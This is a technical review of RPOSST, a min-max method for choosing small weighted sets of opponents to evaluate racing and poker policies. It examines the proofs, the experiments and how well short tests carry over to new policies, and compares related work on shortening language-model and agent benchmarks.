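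The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to a sum of random errors when each error averages zero given everything that happened before it. Such errors tend to cancel out. In RPOSST, the randomness in one round can shift the regret by at most 2L. Over 500 rounds with L = 1, the largest possible shift is 1,000, but by the inequality, the chance of a shift above 110 is at most 5%. Morrill and colleagues adapt this step from *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020), which applies the same argument to learners that see only random estimates of their losses.

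### Why only the best set needs good weights

The proof does not require good weights for all 1,035 pairs of test cases at once. Guaranteeing that would usually mean dividing the allowed failure probability, q, among the pairs. With q = 10% overall, each pair would be allowed about 0.01%, so the factor 1/q would rise from 10 to more than 10,000, and the developer would need about a million times as many rounds.

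The proof avoids this because the developer keeps only one set. Suppose the set of c2 and c3 can reach a loss of 0.12 but ends up with weights that give 0.14. The program compares the losses of all the sets and picks the lowest, so the finished test has a loss of at most 0.14. If the set of c1 and c3 has poor weights and a loss of 0.20, the program rejects it, and it doesn't matter that better weights would have lowered its loss to 0.15. The regret bound therefore has to hold only for the set that can reach V*. Nobody knows in advance which set that is, but the result matrix and the uncertainty distribution determine it before the first draw.

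This argument covers a full search over sets of size m, but not the loop that adds test cases a few at a time. If the developer makes some test cases compulsory, the guarantee holds only relative to other tests that contain them.

### What the random stopping round costs

Because of the factor 1/q, a small q requires many more rounds. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so the number needed for a given gap grows with 1/q². Lowering q from 50% to 10% requires 25 times as many rounds, and lowering it again to 1% multiplies that number by another 100.

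The factor applies only when the program keeps the weights from a single round. Johanson and colleagues prove their result for the average strategy without it. If the developer of a short test averages the weights, the confidence level enters only through a logarithm. *Learning-Augmented Private Algorithms for Multiple Quantile Release* (2022), a paper on private data analysis, includes a general theorem of this kind for convex losses that depend on independent random draws. The sampled version of RPOSST fits its conditions, because each draw of N pairs defines a convex loss, the average of the k largest errors. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap for the averaged weights is at most

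Regret(T)/T + 2L√(2 ln(2/δ)/T)

The table compares the guarantees for two test cases with G = L = 1, p = δ = 5% and q = 10%. The last column leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong set.

| Pairs | Weights kept | Bound after 500 rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact CVaR | Best round | 0.13 | 80,000 | 100% |
| Sampled | Random round | 3.5 | 60 million | 86% |
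| Sampled | Average | 0.37 | 680,000 | 95% |

A bound of 3.5 is useless when no error can exceed 1, so a developer who has to sample should average the weights. The exact calculation is even better if the pairs form a finite list.

Chen and Bowling had an even weaker guarantee for their treatment plans. The gap it allows grows in proportion to the number of situations in which the plan must make a decision. Their diabetes model has 6,813 situations, and their formula requires about 300 trillion rounds for a gap of 0.1, with a failure probability of 10% and total rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. The sampled version of RPOSST needs about 600,000 rounds for the same gap (with p and q as in the table), because the tester makes only one decision. Chen and Bowling still found useful plans. Such bounds describe how the gap shrinks as the rounds increase, but they are a poor guide to how many rounds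 a developer should run.

### Slips in the printed proofs

The theorem and its constants hold up, but several details in the supplement could mislead someone who wants to calculate with them.

The symbol m has two meanings. In the regret bound, it is the number of test cases in the short test. In the bound for Successive Rejects, it is the number of alternatives, which Audibert and colleagues call K in the original theorem. The proof carries m over from one bound to the other without renaming it. With 46 opponents and a test size of two, there are 1,035 alternatives. If every other pair of test cases has a loss 0.1 higher than the best pair, the bound with K = 1,035 guarantees a 95% chance of picking the best pair after about 12 million draws, whereas mistakenly using the test size of two for K would give about 600 draws.

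α is the probability of failure in the theorem but the probability of success in the proof. The theorem also gives its rate as e^(−T₂), which omits a large constant. In the same example, reducing the bound on α by 63% takes another 727,000 draws.

When sets are nearly tied, the bound on α is much worse. A developer who would accept any set within 0.1 of the best can more simply draw about 2,130 losses for every set (2.2 million in all) and keep the set with the lowest average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of independent draws, gives this method a 95% chance of success however close the sets are.

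The concentration step is missing a minus sign in the exponent and has L in place of G in one line. The version by Farina and colleagues has the correct signs and leads to the same constant, so the error is only typographical. A remark after the proof gives a dependence on the square root of the pool size, but the theorem has the square root of the test size. The theorem is right, since the program runs a separate copy of regret matching+ for each set.

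The proof relies on keeping the round with the lowest exact loss, which is the rule in the main text. The pseudocode for the CVaR version instead compares rounds by the weighted average of the payoffs, which leaves out the target score, and this slip could change the finished test. For a policy that the test underrates, that average is the policy's score on the short test. In the first eight rounds of the three-policy example, a program that followed the pseudocode would keep round 1, which weights c2 and c3 equally and has a largest error of 0.20. Round 8 has a largest error of 0.174, the lowest of the eight.

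### A small gap and a large error

A test can be the best of its size and still be inaccurate. Suppose a pool has 46 opponents and the developer has 46 tuning policies, each of which beats a different opponent and loses to all the others. On the full test with equal weights, every policy scores 1/46, or about 0.02. Any test with two opponents puts at least half the weight on one of them, so the policy that beats that opponent scores at least 0.5. The largest error is therefore at least 0.5 − 1/46, or about 0.48. RPOSST reaches this error in the first round by weighting the two opponents equally, so the optimality gap is zero even though the test is nearly worthless.

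Morrill and colleagues write in their abstract that the method bounds the error relative to a test that uses the whole pool. The theorem alone doesn't give this bound, because V* can be large. The developer can get it by using the result matrix to calculate the finished test's error for every tuning policy and target weighting. The developer can add test cases if the error is 0.48, but may not care whether a slightly better test exists if it is 0.03. This calculation is more useful than the theorem for deciding whether to use the test, and it works equally well for a test chosen by hand.

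The developer should look at the individual errors as well as the loss, since CVaR is an average. With 148 equally likely pairs and CVaR at 1%, the worst pair gets 68% of the weight. A loss of 0.10 could then hide an error of 0.148 on one pair, if the second-largest error were zero. (That can't happen exactly, but it shows how far apart the two figures can be.)

All these calculations treat the result matrix as exact. When win rates are as noisy as in the Gran Turismo data, spending hours to reduce the optimality gap from 0.05 to 0.01 would mostly fit the test more closely to noise, and the developer would probably gain more by running extra races. The figures also describe only the tuning policies, and whether they carry over to new candidates depends on how similar those candidates are to the tuning policies.

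### Measuring a bad policy accurately

A small test error doesn't mean the policies are good. A driver who loses every race scores 0 on the full test and on every possible short test, so the error is zero and the adversary in RPOSST gains nothing by picking this driver. It would gain more by picking an excellent driver whom the short test underrates by 0.1. In Chen and Bowling's treatment problem, by contrast, the guarantee concerns bad outcomes for patients.

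An accurate test score also doesn't rule out a serious failure on one test case. Suppose the largest error is 0.05 and a candidate scores 0.95 on the short test. If the error limit also holds for this candidate, it scores at least 0.90 on the full test. With 46 equally weighted opponents, it could still lose every race against four of them, because those losses would lower its full score by only 0.087. If one of the four represents a common style of human driving, many players would notice.

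The developer could add target weightings that each put all the weight on a single test case, to bring such failures into the game. The test error would then be small only if the policy's result on every test case was close to its short-test score, and few policies do equally well on every test case. In the three-policy example, policy A gets 1.0 on c1 and 0.0 on c3, so any single score is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, however the tester chooses the test cases and weights.

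## Results on racing and poker policies

The guarantees for RPOSST apply to the tuning policies, but a developer also needs to know how accurately the short test will score policies not used to build it. Morrill and colleagues measured this accuracy on a simple passing game they invented, two years of a computer poker competition, and Gran Turismo 7.

### How the experiments worked

In all three games, the test cases were opponents, and each experiment started from a complete table of results between policies. Morrill and colleagues randomly held out 20%, 40% or 60% of the policies and used the rest as tuning policies. RPOSST used the tuning policies' results to build tests with one, two or three opponents. The researchers compared each held-out policy's score on the short test with its target score. They repeated this for 100 random splits at each hold-out level, running RPOSST for 500 rounds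 with CVaR at 1%.

In each of the four target weightings, an opponent's weight was proportional to exp(−β × r), where r is the tuning policies' average result against that opponent and β is 0, 1, 2 or 4. Setting β to 0 gives the plain average. With β = 4, an opponent that the tuning policies beat 30% of the time counts about five times as much as one they beat 70% of the time.

Morrill and colleagues used the same four weightings to build the tests and to check them, so the experiments measure accuracy on unfamiliar policies only under priorities that the developer had already listed.

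### The three games

In Racing Arrows, the invented game, a faster follower tries to pass a leader. Each player secretly picks an angle in a half-circle and travels forward a distance of speed × sin(angle), where the follower's speed is 1 and the leader's is 0.8. If the two angles are less than 18 degrees apart, the leader blocks the follower and wins. Otherwise, whoever travels further wins. If the leader drives straight ahead, at 90 degrees, it covers 0.8 and blocks a follower who picks 100 degrees. A follower at 117 degrees covers 0.89 and gets past, while one at 135 degrees covers only 0.71 and loses.

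A policy in this game is a single angle, and the main experiments used 50 policies in each role. Apart from exact ties, every result is a win or a loss, so a test with one opponent gives a score of either 0 or 1.

The poker results came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017. The 2012 data covered 12 programs playing a version of two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The 2017 data covered 15 programs playing a version in which they could bet any number of their chips. The programs played each shuffled deck twice, swapping seats in between, to reduce the luck of the deal.

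The Gran Turismo data covered 46 drivers, with 20 races for each pairing. In one version, a driver's result was its share of wins, and in the other, both drivers received −1 for any race with a collision. Morrill and colleagues left the game's three built-in drivers out of the collision version because they avoid contact so reliably that the penalty would not have changed their results.

### What each baseline leaves out

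Morrill and colleagues compared RPOSST with five simpler methods.

| Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Minimax uniform | Tuned weights: it looks for the smallest worst-case error with equal weights |
| Iterative minimax | The joint search: it adds one opponent at a time, and can change the weights only by picking the same opponent again |
| Minimax (TNP) uniform | Tuned weights and uncertainty about priorities: its adversary chooses only the policy |
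| Minimax (TTD) uniform | Tuned weights and a worst-case policy: its adversary chooses only the target weighting |
| Miniaverage uniform | Tuned weights and the adversary: it minimises the average error |

Comparing minimax uniform with miniaverage uniform shows how much the adversary helps. Comparing RPOSST with minimax uniform mostly shows how much the tuned weights help, because CVaR at 1% is identical to the worst case when there are 100 or fewer equally likely pairs. This was the case in all the poker experiments, which had at most 12 tuning policies and so at most 48 pairs, and in the racing experiments with 60% of the policies held out. These experiments are therefore little help for choosing between CVaR levels.

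A test with one opponent has no weights to tune, so in the worst-case setting RPOSST, minimax uniform and iterative minimax must choose the same opponent, unless several are tied. This probably helps explain why the methods usually differed less on one-opponent tests than on two-opponent tests.

### Where the tuned weights helped

The main comparison used two-opponent tests with 20% of the policies held out. Morrill and colleagues ranked the pairs of held-out policy and target weighting by test error and plotted the expected errors over the 100 splits.

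| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| Racing Arrows, both roles | RPOSST and minimax uniform well ahead of the others on the hardest pairs |
| Poker, 2012 | RPOSST among the methods with the lowest errors |
| Poker, 2017 | RPOSST well ahead on the four hardest pairs |
| Gran Turismo, win rate | RPOSST ahead on the four hardest pairs |
| Gran Turismo, collision penalty | All methods close together, with higher errors than for win rate |

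The largest improvement was in the 2017 poker data. Morrill and colleagues attribute it to RPOSST's ability to set weights freely, which no other method had. The betting rules may also have contributed, because results against some opponents are likely to vary widely when programs can bet any number of chips. In a two-opponent test with equal weights, such an opponent counts for half of the test, but RPOSST can give it much less weight.

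The improvement may also apply to fewer programs than it appears to. Each split has only 12 pairs, from three held-out programs and four target weightings, and the four hardest could easily be one program paired with each of the four weightings.

In Racing Arrows, equal weights worked about as well as tuned ones, so the benefit came from the adversary. Robust methods tended to beat miniaverage uniform across the games. Minimax (TNP) uniform typically beat minimax (TTD) uniform, so protecting against awkward policies usually mattered more than protecting against changing priorities. But all four target weightings came from the same formula, and a developer with more sharply conflicting priorities might find the opposite.

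The higher errors in the collision version are hard to interpret. Morrill and colleagues write that they rescaled all results to lie between 0 and 1, in which case no test error can exceed 1. But the error scale for the 2017 poker data in their supplement goes past 2, so those plots must use other units. If the racing plots also use the original units, the collision results span −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and the same relative error would look twice as large. The collision version may still be harder, since its score combines speed with clean driving, but it's impossible to tell how much harder from the plots alone.

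Longer tests were usually more accurate, especially with RPOSST, though the differences were modest. The ranking of the methods stayed the same across test sizes and hold-out levels.

Another experiment was closer to the intended use, where a developer builds a test once and applies it to many later policies. Morrill and colleagues created 500 Racing Arrows policies for each role and held out 96% of them, this time also removing them from the pool of opponents. RPOSST built its tests from 20 tuning policies and 20 opponents, then used them to score 480 new policies. It was almost always among the best methods. But the task was easier than it sounds, because every policy is a single angle and 20 random angles already cover much of the half-circle.

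### Two opponents instead of 46

For Gran Turismo, Morrill and colleagues took 43 saved copies from a single training run: one after epoch 5, one after epoch 200, and one every 75 epochs from 1,000 to 4,000. All 43 drove the same Chevrolet Corvette at Trial Mountain, a track with long straights and sharp turns that offers many places to overtake. The three built-in drivers had cars and tyres that made them competitive. The cars started side by side from a standstill, and the drivers swapped sides for half of the races.

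In 90 of the 100 runs with two-opponent tests and 20% held out, RPOSST chose opponents 16 and 41. Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), a blog post about the method, explains this kind of choice with a simpler example. Five drivers form a ladder in which each one always beats those below it. A win scores 1, a loss −1, and a race against oneself 0. Morrill and colleagues give the largest errors for several short tests on a conference poster:

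| Opponents in the test | Weights | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1 | 1.4 |
| Middle | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second and fourth | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 |
| First, third and fifth | 0.27, 0.47 and 0.27 | 0.07 |

The strongest opponent beats four of the five drivers, so races against it don't distinguish those four. The middle opponent separates the weak drivers from the strong ones, and the second and fourth opponents together divide the drivers into three groups.

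Opponent 41 in Gran Turismo has a similar role to the middle driver. It wins about half its races, so it splits the field fairly evenly, but results near 50% are noisy. Opponent 16 is weaker, though the worst policies still lose to it, and the best beat it almost every time. For a policy that wins 95% of its races against opponent 16, the standard error of the win rate is less than half that of an even match. Opponent 16 helps to identify both the worst and the best policies, and opponent 41 adds a more demanding comparison.

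Together, the two results pointed to policies 1, 29 and 43 as the strongest. Policy 1 was a built-in driver in an overpowered car, so the candidates for release were 29 and 43. The full table with all 46 opponents pointed to the same three policies.

This shows that two opponents can summarise the table well enough to find the leaders. The result is weaker evidence about new policies, because each of the 46 drivers was a tuning policy in about 80% of the runs. Morrill and colleagues identified the leaders from the darkest columns of a colour-coded chart and did not report how closely the two full rankings agreed.

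Sony AI describes the change from 46 opponents to two as a 23-fold reduction in testing time. At 20 races per opponent, each new candidate needs 40 races instead of 920. Filling the table took 20,700 races, so the short test saves races overall only from the 24th new candidate onwards.

### How consistent the choices were

A method that picks different opponents whenever the tuning policies change slightly is hard to interpret and reproduce. Morrill and colleagues counted how often each method chose each pair in the 100 Gran Turismo runs:

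| Method | Most frequent pair | Runs | Next pair | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (TNP) uniform | 16 and 40 | 92 | 16 and 36 | 4 |
| RPOSST | 16 and 41 | 90 | 19 and 41 | 3 |
| Iterative minimax | 32 and 39 | 87 | 31 and 39 | 3 |
| Minimax uniform | 16 and 41 | 40 | 9 and 34 | 37 |
| Miniaverage uniform | 12 and 37 | 5 | 1 and 40 | 4 |
| Minimax (TTD) uniform | 6 and 43 | 4 | 1 and 28 | 4 |

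Any two random sets of tuning policies shared about 80% of their members, so some consistency is unsurprising. But the methods that average over policies had the same overlap and kept changing their choice. Many pairs of opponents probably have nearly the same average error, so small changes in the data can reorder them. RPOSST's choice also can't have depended on any single tuning policy, because the pair would then have appeared in only about 80 runs.

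Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Iterative minimax chose opponents 32 and 39 almost as reliably, although RPOSST had lower errors on the hardest pairs.

The weights were close to equal. RPOSST chose nine different pairs, and the average weights in each were between 42% and 58%. So when both RPOSST and minimax uniform chose opponents 16 and 41, they would usually have given a policy scores within a few percentage points of each other. Much of RPOSST's advantage in this game may have come from the runs in which minimax uniform chose another pair, such as 9 and 34.

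One run took about 10 seconds for poker and two minutes for Racing Arrows, compared with 90 seconds for Gran Turismo.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

The held-out policies always came from the same population as the tuning policies. In Gran Turismo, this made the two groups very similar. When 20% of the policies are held out, a held-out copy from the middle of the training run has about a 97% chance of having a tuning policy as an immediate neighbour. The poker programs were probably more varied, because competitors submitted them, but each dataset had only 12 or 15.

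Morrill and colleagues published the errors only as curves, so readers can't tell exactly how much RPOSST improved on minimax uniform. The error bars reflect only the random choice of held-out policies, not the variation that new races or a second training run would add.

The experiments also measured errors in scores, but a developer would want to know how often the short test picks the best held-out policy, or how much worse its pick is than the best one. The only detailed result of that kind is the agreement on policies 1, 29 and 43.

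None of the baselines chose opponents at random, a serious omission because Smola found that random choice came close to careful selection on some sets of language-model benchmarks once the test included several cases. Morrill and colleagues ran no experiments on language models, and every test case in their data was an opponent in a two-player game. Whether the method works as well on exam questions or programming tasks remains untested.

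### Replications and use since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments. The closest later work is *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* by Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025). They do not cite RPOSST, and they write that, as far as they know, using several policies to judge a test case's general value is new.

Betten and colleagues trained more than 100 policies on each of four simplified Atari games. Their test cases were game situations, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. They used 15 policies to select situations that many policies failed but at least one survived, then tested 20 other policies on them. When the candidate situations came from an existing search tool, these 20 policies failed 5 to 17 percentage points more often on situations selected with 15 policies than on situations selected with one. Using more policies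 for the selection helped, but each additional policy helped less than the one before.

This supports the idea that test cases chosen with several policies carry over to other policies from the same training process. It doesn't confirm RPOSST's accuracy, because Betten and colleagues were looking for difficult situations. Their method gives the highest rating to a situation that 14 of the 15 policies fail, even though it doesn't distinguish between those 14.

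Sony AI presents RPOSST as a response to a real release in February 2023, when it had to choose a version of its racing system, Gran Turismo Sophy, for a limited period in the public game. Its accounts of the permanent release that November describe a different procedure. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), the engineer Florian Fuchs explains that the team first removed policies with too many collisions or slow laps. It then kept those on the Pareto border, meaning that no other policy was at least as good as them on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining policies went through a longer evaluation that included races with every car the release covered. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes automated tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations. Neither account mentions RPOSST, so they don't show whether it has ever helped to select a released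 policy.

A similar two-stage procedure appears in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a study of reward design that also uses Gran Turismo 7. Every five epochs during training, the researchers tested policies on a small subset of cars. They discarded policies that missed certain thresholds and tested the rest on all 552 cars.

The developer could use RPOSST to choose the subset for the first stage, but should probably change its measure of error. The full evaluation will reveal the mistake if the short test overrates a weak policy, but if the short test underrates the best policy, the developer may discard it and never find out. RPOSST accepts any convex measure of error, so the developer could penalize underrating several times as heavily as overrating.

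## Policies unlike those used to build the test

In the racing and poker experiments, the held-out policies came from the same population as the tuning policies. A new training run may produce a different kind of policy, such as a driver that beats opponents no earlier driver could beat. Morrill and colleagues state that the accuracy measured on the tuning policies carries over to new candidates if every candidate is a convex mixture of tuning policies, meaning a weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one. They don't write out a proof, but it takes only a few lines, and a small change extends it to candidates that nearly meet the condition.

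### Mixtures of tuning policies

Let r_i be a candidate's result on test case i. As before, v_i is the weight of that test case in the short test and w_i is its target weight. The candidate's signed error is

e(r) = Σ_i (v_i − w_i) r_i

which is positive when the short test scores the candidate too high. The test error is the absolute value of this number. Now suppose the candidate's results are a mixture of the tuning policies' results, so that r_i = Σ_j λ_j R_ij. Putting this into the formula gives

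e(r) = Σ_j λ_j e_j

where e_j is the signed error of tuning policy j. The candidate's signed error is therefore an average of the tuning policies' signed errors, and it can't be further from zero than the largest of them.

In the three-policy example, the best short test puts weights of 0.6 on c2 and 0.4 on c3, and its largest error is 0.12. An even mixture of A and B scores 0.8 on c1, 0.45 on c2 and 0.4 on c3. Its short-test score is 0.43 and its target score is 0.55, so the error is again 0.12. The errors don't cancel because the short test underrates both A and B. The test slightly overrates C, so the errors for A and C partly cancel, and an even mixture of the two has an error of only 0.04.

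A mixture can be a real policy, such as a driver that tosses a coin before each race to decide whether to drive like A or B. Its expected results are exactly the average of A's and B's. A policy saved halfway between two others in a training run may not be a mixture of them, because it can do better or worse than both on some test cases.

The same argument applies when priorities change. If the new target weighting is a mixture of the listed ones, the error is at most the largest error across all pairs of tuning policy and listed weighting. In either case, the limit is the largest single error, not the CVaR loss.

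### Candidates outside the mixtures

Very few candidates will be exact mixtures. With 46 test cases, a policy's results are a point in 46 dimensions, and the mixtures of 40 tuning policies fill at most 39 of them. It makes more sense to ask how far a candidate is from the nearest mixture. If it is within d of some mixture on every test case, the formula for the signed error gives

test error ≤ largest tuning error + d × Σ_i |v_i − w_i|

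Each set of weights adds up to one, so the sum on the right is at most 2 and the error grows by at most 2d. In the three-policy example the sum is 0.67, because the short test contains most of the pool. For two equally weighted opponents out of 46 the sum is 1.91, which is close enough to 2 that a developer with a large pool can just use 2d.

Suppose a new policy D scores 0.0 on c1 and 0.9 on both c2 and c3. Its short-test score is 0.9 but its target score is 0.6, an error of 0.30. The nearest mixture of A, B and C is 0.51 away from D on every test case, and the limit on the error with the exact sum is 0.46. With 2d, the limit would be above 1, too high to rule out any possible error.

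A policy can be far from every mixture without having a large error. One that scored 0.1 higher than C on every test case would not be a mixture of A, B and C, but its error would be 0.04, the same as C's. Both sets of weights add up to one, so a uniform improvement raises the short-test score and the target score equally. An improvement that varies between test cases can raise them by different amounts, which can make the error larger.

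The formula also applies to a policy that continues a trend. Suppose the change from an early copy P to a late copy Q continues by another 50%, so that the new policy's results are 1.5 times Q's minus 0.5 times P's. If the largest tuning error is 0.12, the new policy's error can reach 1.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.24. This happens only if the short test overrates one copy by 0.12 and underrates the other by 0.12. Continued training in the same direction can therefore double the largest error even if no new kind of behaviour appears.

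### Why the short test can't confirm coverage

The short-test results do give a warning about D, which scores 0.9 on both c2 and c3. No tuning policy scores above 0.8 on either, so D can't be a mixture of tuning policies. A developer can check for this routinely with a small linear program that looks for a mixture matching the candidate's short-test results.

But a candidate can pass this check and still have a very inaccurate short-test score. A policy that scores 1.0 on c1, 0.3 on c2 and 0.4 on c3 has the same short-test results as C. Its short-test score is 0.34 and its target score is 0.57, an error almost twice the largest tuning error. Only a run on c1 would distinguish it from C. In the Gran Turismo pool, the missing information is spread over 44 opponents.

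This kind of mistake is especially likely when the candidates are stronger than the tuning policies. Suppose 10 of the 46 opponents beat every tuning policy. Their rows in the result matrix contain only zeros, so RPOSST can't distinguish them. If the short test includes none of them and a new policy learns to beat all ten, its score on an equally weighted full test rises by 0.22 while its short-test score stays the same. The short test can also overstate an improvement, because RPOSST may include one of the ten to lower scores that would otherwise be too high. If that opponent has a weight of 0.4, a policy that learns to beat it and none of the others gains 0.4 on the short test but only 0.02 on the full one.

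### Noise in the result matrix

The standard error of a win rate p measured over n races is √(p(1 − p)/n), or up to 0.11 for the 20 races behind each Gran Turismo result. If all the true win rates were 50%, about five of the 1,840 measured win rates in a matrix of 46 opponents and 40 policies would be off by 0.35 or more.

The 2d limit would be far too pessimistic here, because independent errors partly cancel. For two equally weighted opponents and the plain average as the target, the standard error of a tuning policy's signed error is at most about 0.08, so a tuning error measured as 0.03 could easily be 0.10.

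Candidates' scores are noisy too, especially on a short test. A full test of 46 opponents with 20 races each averages 920 races, so its standard error is at most 0.016. A test of two opponents with 20 races each averages only 40 races, so its standard error can be up to 0.08. To match the full test's precision at win rates near 50%, the developer would need 460 races against each of the two opponents, which is also 920 in total.

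One race against each of the 46 opponents would have a standard error of at most 0.074. This approach takes only six more races than the short test, requires no tuning policies and has no systematic error for unfamiliar candidates. So if racing a new opponent takes no more work than racing the same one again, a developer should probably spread the races across all the opponents. A short test has a clearer advantage when each test case takes a lot of work to set up, or when repeated runs give nearly the same result.

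### Evidence from language models

The best evidence on what happens when new systems differ from old ones comes from research on language models. Researchers use full results from many older models to try to predict a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The older models act as tuning policies and the questions as test cases.

Most of these methods minimise average error and have no adversary. Their results therefore test the assumption that new systems resemble old ones, which they share with RPOSST, but not RPOSST's min-max method.

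In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. In one experiment, they drew the models used to build each method and the models used to check it at random from the same group. In another, they built each method with the weakest half of the models and checked it on the strongest 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points when each model used for checking answered 50 questions.

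| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, corrected predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was the most accurate method on similar models but among the least accurate on stronger ones. Adding questions hardly reduced its error on the stronger models. With 200 questions, regression on random questions was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Sampling noise would have shrunk with more questions, so most of this error must have been systematic.

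Zhang and colleagues also measured how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions, beyond what their overall accuracy would predict. Nearly every method made larger errors on models that agreed less with the older ones. The plain average showed no such pattern because it doesn't use the older models.

They also write that a random sample of twice the size beats every method, even on similar models. Their own averages don't support this. The best regression had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100. For similar models, using the older results does reduce the number of questions needed.

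In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated the comparison with a better method for similar models. It picks questions that are informative about the overall score but overlap little with each other, then predicts the score with a regression that also uses pairs of answers. The researchers used 30 older models and a tenth of the questions from seven benchmarks. The next table gives the root-mean-square error, which weights large errors more heavily, and the share of model pairs that each method put in the wrong order.

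| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Wrong order, similar | Wrong order, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.9 | 11.4 | 8% | 24% |
| Item response theory combined with a weighted average | 2.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 13% |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 11.7 | 13% | 16% |
| Random questions, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Random questions, corrected predictions | 3.0 | 3.6 | 12% | 12% |

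On stronger models, the plain average of random questions beat every method except the corrected predictions. Using the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest half reduced the new method's error only to 8.6. Bowyer and colleagues observe that the new method tends to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest, as often happens with regression. They advise against using their question sets for models much better or worse than the older ones.

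RPOSST doesn't use regression, so it avoids this problem. Its score is a weighted average of results, like the score in the representative-questions method. That method's error rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 points in the first study but more than doubled in the second. One possible reason is that there were many hard questions that none of the 30 weak models answered correctly. These questions look identical in the data, so a single question with a large weight may represent all of them. The same could happen to RPOSST with opponents that beat every tuning policy.

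Moving to models from a new developer reduces accuracy much less than moving to models with a new level of ability. When Bowyer and colleagues held out whole model families, such as all the Qwen models, their method's error stayed at 1.9 points, and the share of pairs in the wrong order rose only from 9% to 10%.

For AI agents, which use tools over many steps, predicted rankings may hold even when predicted scores don't. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examined eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds (the software that wraps a model and lets it act). Score predictions got worse for new scaffolds and later models, but predicted rankings remained stable. Ndzomga suggests testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed, which cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. This method ranked agents more reliably than random sampling, and more reliably than greedy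 task selection when the agents changed.

A developer who only needs to choose one policy may therefore be able to tolerate a shift that affects all candidates equally. But a shift isn't guaranteed to do so. Bowyer and colleagues' best method for models similar to those used to build the test got a quarter of the pairs wrong on stronger models.

The success of random questions doesn't justify picking two opponents at random, because an average over two opponents can be much less precise than one over 50 questions. The average of 50 right-or-wrong answers has a standard error of at most 0.07. If a policy's win rates vary across opponents with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over two random opponents has a standard error of about 0.21, before counting noise from the races. This fits Smola's finding that careful selection matters less in larger tests.

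### Predicting newly released models

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict whole benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Their program, BenchPress, describes each model by its general level and two other numbers, and uses these to predict the missing scores.

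BenchPress was tested on 27 newly released models, each time using only models released earlier. Its median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

Part of this improvement comes from counting the known scores as predictions with zero error. A typical model in the table has about 31 scores, so with ten known, almost a third of the "predictions" are exact by definition. The reported median error is therefore at about the 26th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress had to predict. Extra scores probably do help, but less than these figures suggest.

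Their experiments on what makes a model predictable are more useful for building a short test. Predictions got worse when they removed the older models most similar to the new one. For the newest third of models, a table of models from the middle third gave better predictions than one from the oldest third. Removing other models from the same company had no clear effect, which agrees with the finding on model families.

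### Letting the results decide the size of the test

RPOSST fixes the number of test cases in advance. *BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) lets the number depend on the model under test. Its program starts by assuming that the new model will do about as well on each question as the older models did on average, and that if the older models had similar results on two questions, the new model will too. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the full score and the uncertainty around it. It stops when the estimate has settled and the 95% interval is narrower than a limit set by the user (0.5 to 3 percentage points in the experiments).

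Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the program on the ten strongest models, after removing the next strongest 20% to create a gap in ability. The program still beat the plain average of random questions on every benchmark. They present this result as an answer to Zhang and colleagues, who are sceptical of careful selection.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems because the program picks questions at random when many of them have identical results across the older models. With right-or-wrong scores and stronger models, it did this on four of the six benchmarks, so its advantage on those four came from better estimation. On the other two, choosing the questions reduced the error by 5% and 9% compared with a version that always picked at random. Choosing questions usually helped more when the program could use the probability a model gave to the right answer, which carries more information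 than a right-or-wrong score.

A similar rule could help with an unfamiliar policy, because the developer would keep adding test cases until the score settled. But the candidates' scores would be hard to compare, as with randomly drawn tests. The results are also harder to reproduce, as Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shorter benchmarks.

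### Choosing test cases without any scores

Another approach chooses test cases without using tuning policies. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, convert the text of each question and its answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then use facility location to select between 70 and 200 questions from the 61,498 in 35 benchmarks. Across these sizes, their method reproduced the scores of 18 recent models better than 12 others, including several that used earlier models' results.

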